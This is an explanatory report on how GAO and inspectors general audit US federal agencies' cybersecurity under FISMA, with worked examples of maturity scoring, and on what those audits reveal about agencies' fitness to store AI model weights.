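# The audit record of US federal agency cybersecurity, and what it implies for agencies that hold AI model weights

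## Who audits federal cybersecurity, and against what rules

Two kinds of auditor report publicly on how well US federal agencies protect their data from theft. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and examines agencies across the government. An inspector general (IG) works inside one agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. An agency may receive a copy of a valuable AI model to store on its own computers, for instance to test it, and someone then has to judge whether the agency can keep that copy safe. Most of the public evidence for that judgment comes from these auditors' reports.

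The agency would be guarding files that contain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Developers produce weights through long and expensive training, and a computer loads them to run the model. Developers of the most valuable models usually keep the weights to themselves and sell access through their own servers, where they can refuse a request or close an account. Neither measure works on a stolen copy. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer, and can share the files any number of times. Unlike a leaked password, which a user can change, copied weights keep working whatever the owner does to the original.

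Agencies have lost data before that they could not get back. In a podcast from GAO (2026), Nick Marinos, who leads its information technology and cybersecurity team, recalled the theft in the early 2010s of sensitive information on millions of current and retired federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management. The government offered the victims identity theft protection, but there is no comparable remedy for the owner of stolen weights. For a host (here, an agency or facility that stores a copy of model weights on systems it runs), evidence about keeping intruders out and detecting them before they take the files is therefore more useful than evidence about cleaning up afterwards.

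### Who sets the rules and who checks

Congress passed versions of the law on federal information security in October 2000 and November 2002, according to the notes to the US Code on govinfo, the government's publishing site. In December 2014 it replaced the 2002 text with the *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014*, or FISMA. Under FISMA, the head of each agency has the main duty and must provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach would cause. This duty extends to systems that a contractor runs for the agency. The agency head delegates the daily work to a chief information officer, who appoints a senior security official.

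Three other bodies spell out what the duty involves. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets federal security policy and reports the results to Congress every year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the technical standards. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing center, so NIST both writes rules and could itself host model weights. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, monitors civilian agencies, gives them tools and advice, and issues binding operational directives, which order them to deal with a particular threat or weakness.

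Congress defined those directives as compulsory, but agencies often fail to carry them out. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) describes a report by the Homeland Security inspector general on one directive, which gave agencies until June 2025 to adopt secure settings for cloud software. Of 102 civilian agencies, 88 had not adopted all of the mandatory settings by then, and 78 still had not in February 2026. The neglected settings included multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The totals count any agency that missed even one mandatory setting, so they do not show how far short each agency fell. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to make agencies comply fully and on time.

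OMB's rules are unsettled. It has normally issued a FISMA memorandum for each fiscal year, most recently Young's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025), signed five days before the change of administration. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) noted at the end of September 2026, as the next fiscal year was closing, that OMB had not yet issued guidance for that year. Meanwhile, OMB has changed some of the policies that the 2025 memorandum relies on. In January 2026 it dropped the government-wide requirement that software producers attest to secure development practices, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains. In May it withdrew its 2021 requirements for logging, the records of system activity that investigators rely on after a break-in, and asked agencies for new plans under a looser,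 risk-based approach, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Because auditors apply the rules in force at the time, two reports a year or two apart may use different tests, and a reader comparing them has to check which rules each one applied.

The checking runs on two schedules. Every agency must have an independent evaluation of its security program each year, which its inspector general either performs or hands to an outside auditor. The Commerce Department's fiscal 2026 evaluation began on April 15, 2026, when an assistant inspector general announced it to the department's chief information officer in a one-page notice, Scott's *Fiscal Year 2026 FISMA Compliance Evaluation* (2026). Outside auditors often evaluate smaller bodies. The Treasury office of inspector general's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation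 Report* (2026) covers one such case, in which an accounting firm evaluated a council that oversees restoration of the Gulf Coast, using questions dated April 2025. Those questions come from CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). They range from governance and identity management to incident response, and the evaluator answers each with a maturity level from 1 to 5.

Congress requires GAO to report periodically on how well agencies protect their information, but GAO does not review each agency every year. It chooses subjects that may cover the whole government or focus on one department. Marinos described technical reviews that end in hundreds of recommendations. When his team finds a weakness, it tells the agency immediately and publishes later, so the agency may have fixed dozens of problems by the time a report appears. GAO has made about 4,000 cybersecurity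 recommendations since 2010, and agencies have carried out roughly 3,300. Neither GAO nor an IG can order an agency to fix a problem. A recommendation stays open until the agency has fully made the change, and some stay open for years.

The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that inspector general offices in the cabinet departments are producing fewer audits and investigations, after a year in which the president removed inspectors general and cut their offices. Three of the departmental offices have lost at least a quarter of their staff. Fewer published findings about a department may therefore reflect either better security or less auditing.

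### One file server, step by step

Most of what auditors criticize is a failure to carry out part of a standard procedure, which an OMB circular requires agencies to follow and NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) describes. Its seven steps are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. For example, an office in an agency might keep a file server for contracts, draft reports and test data lent by private companies. In the prepare step, the agency decides who is responsible for the server and how much risk to accept.

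The office then assigns an impact level based on how much harm would follow if outsiders read the files (a loss of confidentiality), someone altered or destroyed them (integrity), or staff could not get at them (availability). The scale comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems*. Low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means "severe or catastrophic" harm, as quoted by the training site Cybrary. The server's overall level is the highest of the three ratings. If the office rated confidentiality moderate, because companies would stop lending data after a leak, and rated the other two low, the server would be a moderate system.

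Now suppose the office copies a set of model weights onto the same server. It should rate the server again, but the right rating isn't obvious. The standard refers to harm to the organization's operations, its assets and individuals. Theft of the weights would hurt the developer first, and then perhaps people who have never dealt with the agency. An official thinking mainly of the agency's own work could in good faith leave the rating at moderate, while one who counted the wider damage would rate the server high. Because the rating determines how much protection the server gets, it is among the first things to ask a host about.

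The office next selects security controls, which are specific safeguards such as multifactor authentication. NIST maintains a catalog of controls and a baseline, or starting set, for each impact level, with more controls at higher levels. In a bulletin published when the scale was new, NIST (2004) called the categorization "the starting point" for this selection. The office then adapts the baseline to its own risks. NIST amended the catalog in August 2025 but did not change the baselines. That same month, it invited comments on a concept paper about overlays, which are versions of the control set adapted to AI systems.

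The office puts the controls in place and documents how each one works, and an assessor then tests them. According to NIST, the assessor must determine whether the controls are present, work as intended and produce the desired result. A server can pass the first test but fail the others. On the imaginary server, the assessor finds that multifactor authentication works for ordinary staff but that two old administrator accounts still require only a password.

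The server may still go online despite that finding. A senior official, called the authorizing official, reads the results and decides whether to grant an authorization to operate. Butler and Douglas, in a guide for software teams that build government systems, define this as a management decision to let the system run and "to explicitly accept the risk." Their definition covers risk to other organizations and the nation as well as to the agency, so the official should consider the wider harm from stolen weights even if the office overlooked it when setting the impact level. The official in the example might sign on condition that the office fixes the two accounts within ninety days. An authorization to operate records that a named person knew about certain weaknesses and found them tolerable. It does not certify that the system is secure, though people outside government sometimes think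 it does.

The two accounts go into a remediation plan, which federal documents call a plan of action and milestones. It lists each known weakness and the dates by which the agency intends to address it. Congress requires every agency to have a process for addressing these weaknesses. A long plan can be a good sign, because thorough testing finds more weaknesses, but overdue entries are a worse sign.

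Monitoring then continues for as long as the server runs. The agency must test the controls of every system in its inventory at least once a year, and more often where the risk is greater. This requirement doesn't cover a server that nobody entered in the inventory. If intruders get in, the agency must notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to believe the incident is major, by which time stolen weights could already have been copied and used.

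The yearly IG evaluation is much less extensive than the agency's own testing. Under FISMA, the evaluator has to test a representative subset of systems. The auditors may never have tested the hypothetical file server, and a favorable report on the agency would provide little information about those two administrator accounts.

### Controls a system inherits

An office relies on others to help protect its file server. Whoever runs the building provides the guards and locks. The parent department may operate the identity service that staff use to log in, and its security center may be the only team watching the network at night. These safeguards are called inherited controls because the system relies on them but someone else builds, tests and maintains them. Under NIST's glossary definition of *control inheritance*, the party responsible for the control may be inside or outside the organization,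 and a system may inherit only part of a control. For example, the department's service might check identities while the office decides who may open which folder.

When several systems inherit the same safeguard, one official is responsible for it, whom the NIST glossary calls the *common control provider*. The control on authorization, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, requires one senior official to approve the shared safeguards for use and the official responsible for the file server to accept them before the server begins operating. An agency can also adopt a whole authorization from another organization. Rise8, a software company that quotes the NIST text, describes an "authorization to use," in which one organization relies on the evidence another has already assembled for a system.

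Audits of the parent department are useful for judging a host because the host can inherit security controls from the department. If auditors find that a department fails to remove the accounts of people who have left, every server that depends on its identity service has the same problem, however careful the office that runs the server. A laboratory with its own network and log-in system inherits less, and a finding about a sister bureau may not apply to it at all. Working out which findings apply to a system requires the list of controls it inherits, which is in a security plan that agencies do not usually publish.

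### Ordinary systems, restricted information and national security systems

The rules described so far for ordinary federal systems mostly also apply to systems that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that the government restricts from release. The companies' test data on the imaginary server could well qualify, and a developer's unreleased weights probably could too, if the developer lent them in confidence and the government did not classify them. The CUI label restricts who may see the files and how staff must handle them, but the server remains subject to ordinary FISMA oversight. The same inspector general evaluates the program, and CISA's directives still apply to a civilian agency.

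National security systems are treated differently. Congress defined them as systems used for intelligence, for codes and code-breaking connected with national security, for the command of military forces, or for weapons, along with any other system critical to a military or intelligence mission. A system also qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Payroll and similar routine business software does not qualify merely because a military mission depends on it.

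NIST's standards apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems approve them. CISA's directives do not cover these systems, and OMB keeps little more than general oversight of compliance and its annual report to Congress. Young could only encourage agencies to draw on the 2025 guidance when managing them. Agencies must still arrange a yearly evaluation, but the agency head chooses who performs the part covering these systems, and OMB receives only a summary and an assessment of that part.

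The same weights could fall on either side of this line. If the imaginary agency moved them from its file server to a classified network, it would probably protect them better, but outsiders would lose most of their ways to check that protection.

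## Reading GAO's high-risk listing of federal cybersecurity

GAO's broadest public judgment on federal cybersecurity is an entry on its High-Risk List, which covers government activities that GAO considers seriously vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement, or in need of transformation. Information security has been on the list since 1997. Someone judging an agency as a host for model weights can easily misread the entry, because it covers the whole government and much that is unrelated to agencies' own computers.

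### How an area gets on the list and comes off it

GAO started the list in 1990 with 14 areas and updates it at about the start of each new Congress. The latest edition, *Heightened Attention Could Save Billions More and Improve Government Efficiency and Effectiveness* (2025), lists 38 areas. When GAO considers adding an area, it looks mainly at what is at stake, including whether the risk involves matters such as national security, public health or privacy, and whether it could lead to program failure, injury or loss of life. At least $1 billion must also be at risk, for instance through stolen or damaged assets. GAO then considers what officials are already doing about the problem and whether it is working.

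GAO's *High Risk List* defines five criteria an area must meet to come off the list. Leadership commitment means strong support from top leaders. Capacity means enough people and resources to resolve the risk. An action plan must identify the root cause and the solutions, and provide for substantially completing the corrective measures. Monitoring requires a program that independently checks whether those measures work and will last. Demonstrated progress means officials can show they are carrying out the measures and resolving the problem.

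GAO rates each criterion as met, partially met or not met. "Met" means no significant work remains, and "not met" means officials have done little or nothing. Everything in between is "partially met," so an area can improve or worsen a lot without its rating changing. The first three criteria cover preparation (leadership, staffing and planning), so the government could meet them before any system became harder to break into.

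GAO has removed 29 areas from its high-risk list since 1990. Their time on the list ranged from three years for the 2010 census to 29 years for the Defense Department's supply chain management. GAO found that it had narrowed or removed nearly 52 percent of all the areas listed between 1990 and 2021.

### The cybersecurity entry and its 2025 ratings

GAO's high-risk entry, now called "Ensuring the Cybersecurity of the Nation," began in 1997 with information security across the government. GAO added the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and telecommunications, in 2003, and the privacy of personal information in 2015. The entry might remain even if every agency secured every server, because GAO also wants changes that only Congress can make, such as stronger consumer privacy law.

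In the February 2025 update, GAO rated leadership commitment as met and the other four criteria as partially met, all unchanged from 2023. GAO based the leadership rating on the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in the White House in January 2021 to lead the national effort, and on the Senate's confirmation of its second director in December 2023. The rating covers national leadership, so an individual department's leaders may be much better or much worse.

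On capacity, GAO credited 24 agencies with taking steps to identify and categorize their vacant technology and cybersecurity jobs. It also found gaps, including that NIST needs to better assess the performance of its cybersecurity education program. That program is a partnership that promotes training across the country, so the finding is not about NIST's own defenses, which are what would matter if NIST hosted model weights.

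The action plan consisted of a national strategy, which the White House published in March 2023, and a plan with 69 initiatives, which followed in July. GAO objected that these documents lacked outcome measures and cost estimates. According to GAO's *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation* (2024), the cyber director's office agreed to work on the measures but refused to estimate costs, partly because OMB restricts what agencies may disclose about future budgets. A second version of the plan, issued in May 2024 with 100 initiatives, still lacked both the measures and the estimates.

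Under the monitoring criterion, GAO wanted OMB to improve its measures of agencies' security programs so that they reflect performance more accurately. Under demonstrated progress, GAO acknowledged some improvements but listed ten actions the government still urgently needed to take, including fully implementing incident response requirements.

These ratings are now almost two years old. GAO based them on work done up to the end of the previous Congress, before the change of administration, so they don't reflect the staff cuts at inspector general offices or OMB's policy changes in 2026. The leadership rating may be the most out of date. Gene Dodaro, the Comptroller General who signed the 2025 update, later told a senator he was concerned "we're taking our foot off the gas at CISA," as FedScoop reported. CISA then had only an acting director, and the Senate had not yet confirmed the nominee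 to replace him.

### The part that concerns agencies' own systems

Since 2018, GAO has divided the subject into four challenge areas, which together contain the ten urgent actions. In the June 2024 report, GAO counted the recommendations it had made in each area in public reports since 2010.

| Challenge area | What it covers | Public recommendations | Not implemented by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
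| Strategy and oversight | National strategy, supply chains, the cybersecurity workforce, emerging technologies | 396 | 170 (43%) |
| Federal systems and information | Government-wide security initiatives, agencies' security programs, response to incidents | 839 | 221 (26%) |
| Critical infrastructure | The federal role in protecting services such as power and telecommunications | 126 | 64 (51%) |
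| Privacy and sensitive data | Protection of personal data, limits on collecting it | 249 | 112 (45%) |

Someone judging a host mainly needs the row on federal systems and information. It accounts for just over half of the recommendations and has the lowest share outstanding, so the overall figures make agencies look slower to fix their own systems than they are. Most of the infrastructure work involves dealing with private companies. GAO's podcast gives the example of the Agriculture Department working with farmers and food companies on basic security standards, which has no bearing on whether an agency can protect a set of files.

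GAO's findings on federal systems are much more specific than its high-risk ratings. In September 2023, GAO reported that the State Department had completed the authorization process for only 44 percent of its 494 information systems. The department's bureaus bought much of their own equipment and ran many of their own systems, which limited what the chief information officer could do to secure them. In December 2023, GAO found that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had not fully set up the logging that OMB then required. According to the same report, inspectors general had rated the security programs of 15 of those 23 agencies ineffective.

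A few relevant findings appear under other headings. GAO's privacy section reports that the Internal Revenue Service had an incomplete inventory of the systems that process or store taxpayer information, which limited its ability to check that contractors were not gaining unauthorized access. A host that let contractors handle model weights would have the same problem if it did not know everywhere the files were stored. The strategy section covers the compromise of SolarWinds, a company whose network management software many agencies used. Russian intelligence breached several of those agencies through that software. Readers can skip most of the rest of the report, but would benefit from searching all of it for the host's name and the products it uses.

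### What the recommendation counts measure

GAO has published two very different totals for the cybersecurity recommendations it has made since 2010. In June 2024, it counted 1,610, of which agencies had implemented 1,043 (65 percent) and had not implemented 567. Eight months later, it counted 4,387, of which 3,623 (83 percent) were "implemented or closed" and 764 were not fully implemented.

The June 2024 total covers only public reports, while the larger total evidently includes recommendations from limited-distribution reports, which GAO gives to agencies but does not publish. New recommendations cannot explain the difference, since GAO made fewer than 300 between its 2023 and 2025 updates. The 2025 update describes a limited-distribution report on the National Institutes of Health that contained 219 recommendations. Recommendations from such reports can make up most of an agency's list.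 In January 2026, GAO identified 95 open recommendations for the State Department's chief information officer and classed 71 of them as sensitive (GAO 2026).

Subtracting the public total from the overall total leaves about 2,800 unpublished recommendations, of which about 200 are still open, for a completion rate of around 93 percent. This estimate is rough because the two counts have different dates and the larger one includes recommendations that GAO closed without full implementation. Still, 93 percent is well above the 65 percent rate for public recommendations. This is probably because unpublished recommendations tend to ask for narrow technical repairs, such as correcting a setting on one system, while public ones more often ask an agency to build or reform a program. The National Institutes of Health implemented 216 of its 219 recommendations. If this explanation is right, small fixes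 raise the overall 83 percent rate considerably, and the public rate is a better guide to how agencies handle harder problems.

Both rates are evidence that agencies usually act on GAO's recommendations, but they don't measure how secure the agencies are. They count trivial and critical recommendations equally and leave out any weakness that GAO never examined. They also depend on how much auditing GAO has done recently. In December 2022, GAO had made 712 public recommendations on federal systems, and nearly 21 percent were outstanding. By May 2024, the total was 839 and the outstanding share had risen to 26 percent. This was because GAO had added 127 recommendations, each of which counted as unimplemented from the day it appeared, and not because agencies had undone earlier work. If GAO stopped auditing, the completion rate would rise as agencies worked through the existing recommendations.

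GAO's priority recommendations, which it singles out for the attention of department and agency heads, give some idea of how serious the open problems are. In April 2023, according to FCW's *Cybersecurity still 'high risk' in GAO's book after over 25 years*, 52 of 133 priority recommendations were open, as were more than 850 cybersecurity recommendations overall. By January 2025, 56 of 170 priority recommendations were open. The open share fell from 39 to 33 percent, but the number open rose slightly.

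The newest totals are too inconsistent to show a trend. In December 2025, *Confronting High Risks and Fiscal Challenges* (Dodaro, 2025) reported 4,441 recommendations, of which 593 were not fully implemented, which would mean 87 percent were complete. Four months later, GAO (2026) reported about 4,000 recommendations, with about 3,300 implemented, which is a smaller total with roughly 700 still open. Rounding may explain part of the difference, or the two statements may count different sets of recommendations.

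Totals for a single department need similar care. *GAO Urges DHS to Address Cybersecurity, Disaster Response Recommendations* (Edwards, 2026) reported 507 open recommendations at the Department of Homeland Security in July 2026, but GAO's priorities for the department include disaster response and immigration as well as cybersecurity. A reader assessing a particular host can learn more from the open recommendations about its own systems, including how old they are and what each one would require.

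### What GAO counts as improvement

GAO credits its work on this entry with more than 4,000 benefits since 1997. GAO compiles that total itself, and it is partly a record of GAO's own usefulness, so the follow-up on particular audits is more informative. Besides the repairs at the National Institutes of Health, GAO reported that four departments had carried out 17 of 35 cloud security recommendations from May 2023, and that 24 agencies had carried out 26 of 62 recommendations from 2022 on their privacy programs. Agencies had therefore carried out less than half of each set, nearly two years after the first was issued and more than two years after the second.

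The State Department's record follows the same pattern. GAO described an extensive review there that produced hundreds of recommendations, and officials acted on many of them right away. According to GAO, the recommendations still open in January 2026 included maintaining a department-wide list of major cybersecurity risks and meeting all of OMB's logging requirements. Both require many offices to work together, which usually takes longer than repairing a single system.

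Later audits found similar weaknesses. GAO's 2023 cloud review found that agencies had written plans to monitor their systems continuously but did not always carry them out. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a review of how selected agencies protect data in the cloud, reported in June that some agencies did not fully monitor their security controls, and that some had not documented how they would respond to an incident or recover from one. A host that completes every recommendation from an old audit has fixed what the auditors found at the time, but a reader still needs recent evidence that the fixes have lasted.

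### From "on the list since 1997" to "insecure"

Federal cybersecurity has been on GAO's high-risk list for nearly thirty years, partly for reasons other than poor security. Federal networks would meet GAO's criteria for importance and cost no matter how well agencies defended them. Large permanent activities often stay on the list for decades, and five of the areas GAO listed in 1990 are still there, including Medicare and NASA's acquisitions. GAO has also widened the cybersecurity entry twice, so the government now has to fix more to get it removed.

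Attackers have improved too. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment published in November, describes how AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks. In one case from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign. The attacker reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into several devices, because the devices had weak passwords and no multifactor authentication. An agency that kept the same defenses would have become easier to break into. Agencies reported 30,659 incidents in fiscal 2022 and, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* topic page, 32,211 the next year. These counts are a poor measure of how much attackers have improved, because better detection would raise them just as more attacks would.

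GAO can remove an area from the high-risk list even if it is still important and the threat continues. In 2017, it removed the sharing of terrorism-related information after 12 years because it was satisfied that the government was managing the problem. It has not reached that conclusion about cybersecurity. Its reasons include weaknesses in agencies' own security programs and gaps in national policy. In 2025, GAO also lowered its rating of a related entry, on how the government buys and manages information technology. It noted that many agencies do critical work on decades-old technology with serious security vulnerabilities.

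The listing is evidence of weakness across the government, so federal status alone does not show that a host is secure. But because the listing applies equally to every agency, it gives no basis for choosing between two possible federal hosts or for judging whether the server that would hold the weights is one of the weak ones.

GAO's repeated warnings add little to this. In April 2023, FCW reported, Dodaro told lawmakers that the government was "still not operating at a pace commensurate with the evolving threat." GAO used nearly the same words in February 2025, as did Dodaro that December and GAO's technology assessment of November 2026. None of these statements comes with a measurement of pace, so the repetition shows only that GAO has not changed its mind.

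GAO's more specific work from 2026 is more useful than the high-risk listing. *Cybersecurity*, a GAO report of November 18, examined plans at 22 civilian agencies for "zero trust," an approach in which a network verifies every user and device requesting access, including those already inside. Almost all of the agencies had plans, but by August 2026 only five had addressed all of the OMB and NIST guidance that GAO checked, which includes identifying the users and assets on agency-wide systems. Officials blamed limited staff and money, among other things. Because GAO was reviewing plans, an agency among the five may still have weak defenses, and one among the other 17 may protect a particular system well.

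The next high-risk ratings are due in 2027. The last two updates were in April 2023 and February 2025, and the new Congress meets in January. GAO has said the 2027 edition will reflect what agencies and Congress have done since the last one, so it will contain the first ratings under the current administration. Leadership commitment is the rating to check first because it is the only one of the five that GAO has marked as met.

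## Reading an inspector general's annual FISMA rating

GAO's high-risk entry covers the federal government as a whole, but inspectors general evaluate each agency separately under FISMA every year, so their evaluations can help someone choose between two agencies that might hold model weights. Each evaluation rates the agency "effective" or "not effective" based on a set of scores and a good deal of judgment, and the scores are usually more useful than the overall rating.

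### The questions and the five levels

OMB writes the questions, called metrics, with the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE). The fiscal 2025 set published by CISA has 25 metrics. Twenty are core metrics, which evaluators score every year because they cover high-value controls and the administration's priorities. The other five are supplemental metrics, which evaluators have normally scored every other year, but OMB introduced these five for fiscal 2025.

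The Environmental Protection Agency OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) lists all 25 metrics. They fall into ten subject areas, called domains, and six broader functions from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

| Function | Domains | Core metrics | Supplemental metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Cybersecurity governance; supply chain risk management | 1 | 3 |
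| Identify | Risk and asset management | 5 | 1 |
| Protect | Configuration management; identity and access management; data protection and privacy; security training | 8 | 0 |
| Detect | Information security continuous monitoring | 2 | 1 |
| Respond | Incident response | 2 | 0 |
| Recover | Contingency planning | 2 | 0 |

OMB added the Govern function in fiscal 2025, after NIST put more emphasis on governance in a new version of its framework. OMB also moved supply chain risk from Identify to Govern. Ratings from earlier years therefore have five functions, and an agency's Identify scores from before and after the change measure somewhat different things.

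The function names can be misleading. Detect covers an agency's strategy for monitoring its controls, its continuing assessments of its systems and its tracking of the condition of its equipment, but the metric on detecting and analyzing incidents is under Respond, so someone worried about unnoticed theft needs to read both.

Seven core metrics are the most directly relevant to the theft of files such as model weights. Six are in the Protect function: patching, multifactor authentication for ordinary users, multifactor authentication for administrators, management of administrators' accounts, protection of sensitive data through measures such as encryption, and defenses against exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of data). The seventh is incident detection. The other 18 cover areas such as training, backup plans and inventories, some of which affect theft indirectly.

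The evaluator gives each metric a maturity level from 1 to 5. Removing the accounts of people who have left illustrates the scale. At level 1 (ad hoc), staff delete old accounts when they happen to notice them. At level 2 (defined), the agency has a written procedure but some offices don't follow it. At level 3 (consistently implemented), every office follows the procedure, but nobody measures how well it works. At level 4 (managed and measurable), the agency collects figures, such as how long accounts stay open after a departure, and uses them to make changes. At level 5 (optimized), the whole agency follows the procedure routinely and regularly updates it as threats change.

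OMB regards level 4 as effective. Level 4 differs from level 3 mostly in measurement, so a control at level 3 may stop an intruder just as well as one at level 4. The drop from level 3 to level 2 is more worrying for an agency that holds model weights, because at level 2 the control is missing in some places.

### How the scores become a rating

The evaluator averages the core metrics within each domain and function, and averages the supplemental metrics separately. In the metrics document's sample calculation, an agency scores 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4 on the five core metrics in Identify, which average 3.6. The evaluator then averages the function scores to get a figure for the whole program. OMB tells inspectors general to rely mainly on the core results and to use the supplemental ones as a further data point. The averages do not round automatically to a maturity level, so someone has to decide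 whether 3.6 counts as level 3 or level 4.

This method weights individual metrics very unequally. Govern has one core metric, on supply chains, which counts for a sixth of the program's core average. Protect has eight, including one on exfiltration, and each counts for one forty-eighth. The figures on EPA's completed scoring form match this arithmetic.

Suppose an agency scores level 4 on 19 core metrics and level 1 on exfiltration, because it has no organized way to stop people from sending data out of its network. These scores are invented, but the calculation follows the method above.

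| What the average covers | Metrics at level 4 | Metrics at level 1 | Core average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration alone | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Data protection and privacy domain | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Protect function | 7 | 1 | 3.63 |
| Whole program (mean of six functions) | 19 | 1 | 3.94 |

An inspector general could reasonably call this program effective, even though it lacks the exfiltration defenses that an agency holding model weights most needs. If the agency's single level 1 rating were in supply chain management instead, the overall average would fall to 3.50, a drop eight times as large as the one caused by the missing exfiltration defenses.

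Some auditors have a rule that would reveal the problem. At the Small Business Administration (SBA), auditors reported every metric at level 1 or 2 as a finding, however high the average for its domain, and required a domain average of at least 3.5 for a level 4 rating (SBA OIG, *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act Evaluation Report*, 2026). A reader should look first at the list of findings, then at any individual metric scores the inspector general has published.

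In fiscal 2025, OMB and CIGIE tested a different weighting alongside the existing one. It gives extra weight to eight metrics they consider foundational, because an agency can hardly monitor equipment it has not listed. These metrics cover governance, the analysis that guides contingency plans, and inventories of systems, hardware, software and data. They include none of the seven metrics most relevant to theft, so the new weighting would not have corrected the invented agency's score.

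### How much the inspector general decides

An inspector general may rate a program as effective even if it falls below level 4, provided the lower level suits the agency's mission, resources and risk tolerance. The metrics document gives a hypothetical example in which an inspector general rates the Identify function effective at 3.6 and the Recover function not effective at 3.4. Inspectors general can also consider penetration tests, recent incidents, progress on old recommendations and earlier evaluations whose results have changed little. They must explain their overall ratings and comment on any metric below level 4.

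Inspectors general have used this discretion to rate agencies with similar scores differently. GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) lists the function scores of the 23 large civilian agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. In fiscal 2021, EPA and the Education Department each received level 3 in all five functions. EPA's inspector general rated the agency's program effective, but Education's did not. The Justice and Labor departments scored higher than both, with level 4 in two functions and level 3 in the rest, yet their inspectors general rated their programs not effective.

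EPA's fiscal 2025 evaluation contains another generous judgment. The agency's core metrics in the Identify function averaged 3, with its system and software inventories each at level 2. Its one supplemental metric was at level 4. The inspector general rated the function level 4, citing the calculated average and the discretion OMB allows. All six scores average about 3.2, so the average alone does not explain the rating.

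GAO recommended in March 2022 that OMB create a more precise scale for the overall verdict, because inspectors general were applying the existing one inconsistently. OMB refused, and its director wrote to GAO in December 2023 that the existing scale was precise enough and left room for context. GAO replied that it objected to the two-way verdict, not to the five maturity levels that come before it.

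GAO's argument is stronger for anyone comparing agencies. Discretion lets an inspector general consider facts that an average leaves out, but the word "effective" then means different things at different agencies. It is safer to compare scores on the same metric or to follow one agency over several years, though even then a new evaluator may judge differently.

### Results across the government

Inspectors general rate the security programs of most large civilian agencies not effective. They gave that rating to 18 of the 23 agencies in fiscal 2021 and 15 in fiscal 2022. GAO found that seven agencies had effective programs in fiscal 2020, and the number with effective programs never rose above eight between fiscal 2017 and 2022. These counts leave out the Defense Department, which classifies its results.

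OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) extends the series to fiscal 2023, when eight large agencies were rated effective, the same number as the year before. OMB did not state how many agencies it had counted, but its figures for 2021 and 2022 match GAO's, so 15 of 23 were probably still not effective. The 2023 count may be out of date, and the fiscal 2024 and 2025 editions, if published, would have newer figures.

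Agencies improved on 18 of the 20 core metrics in fiscal 2023, but evidently not by enough to increase the number rated effective, which was unchanged. Scores declined for incident detection and analysis, one of the metrics that matter most to an agency that holds model weights, and for defining who is responsible for controlling changes to systems.

GAO also asked the inspectors general of all 24 large agencies, including Defense, why programs were ineffective. Twenty-one blamed weak management accountability at least in part, 19 pointed to limited resources and 14 to workforce problems. Nine mentioned the difficulty of overseeing departments whose component agencies run their own systems.

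### Five agencies compared

GAO's tables allow a comparison of five agencies in the same year, using the five functions then in force.

| Agency, fiscal 2022 | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Effective |
| EPA | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Health and Human Services | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Not effective |
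| Office of Personnel Management | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Not effective |
| SBA | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |

Education had gained a level in four functions since 2021, while Health and Human Services had not changed in any. The Office of Personnel Management had improved in Protect and Respond but was still at level 2 in the other three functions, years after the theft of federal employees' records. These ratings are four years old, which is too old for choosing a host among the five agencies. They show that an agency can improve quickly or not at all, so even a two-year-old rating needs checking.

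SBA's record shows that an agency chosen for its good practices can later receive low ratings. GAO chose SBA as one of five agencies whose good practices it would study, because each agency's function scores for fiscal 2021 totaled at least 15 out of 25. SBA officials told GAO they had centralized security tools and policies. In fiscal 2025, auditors rated SBA below level 4 in nine of its ten domains. They put six domains at level 2, including identity and access management, and lowered three ratings from the previous year. They scored 18 of the 25 metrics at level 1 or 2.

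The exception was incident response, which the auditors rated level 5. That domain has only two metrics, one on detecting and analyzing incidents and one on handling them. SBA may well respond competently to break-ins, but its other scores suggest that it would have more of them. Officials repeatedly told the auditors that other work had taken priority or that the responsible staff had moved to different tasks. SBA had also not defined how it would inventory its data, so it might have trouble establishing which files an intruder had reached. Good incident response cannot make up for weak access control at an agency that holds model weights.

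EPA's fiscal 2025 results look much better. Its inspector general scored 19 of the 25 metrics at level 4 and rated the program level 4 overall. In the same audit, though, EPA's data loss prevention (DLP) tool failed to stop three of four test emails containing invented personal and financial data. The auditors sent the emails to an outside address with EPA staff watching. The email it blocked contained obviously fake numbers, such as a string of ones. One of the three that got out had a Social Security number and a credit card number in an attachment.

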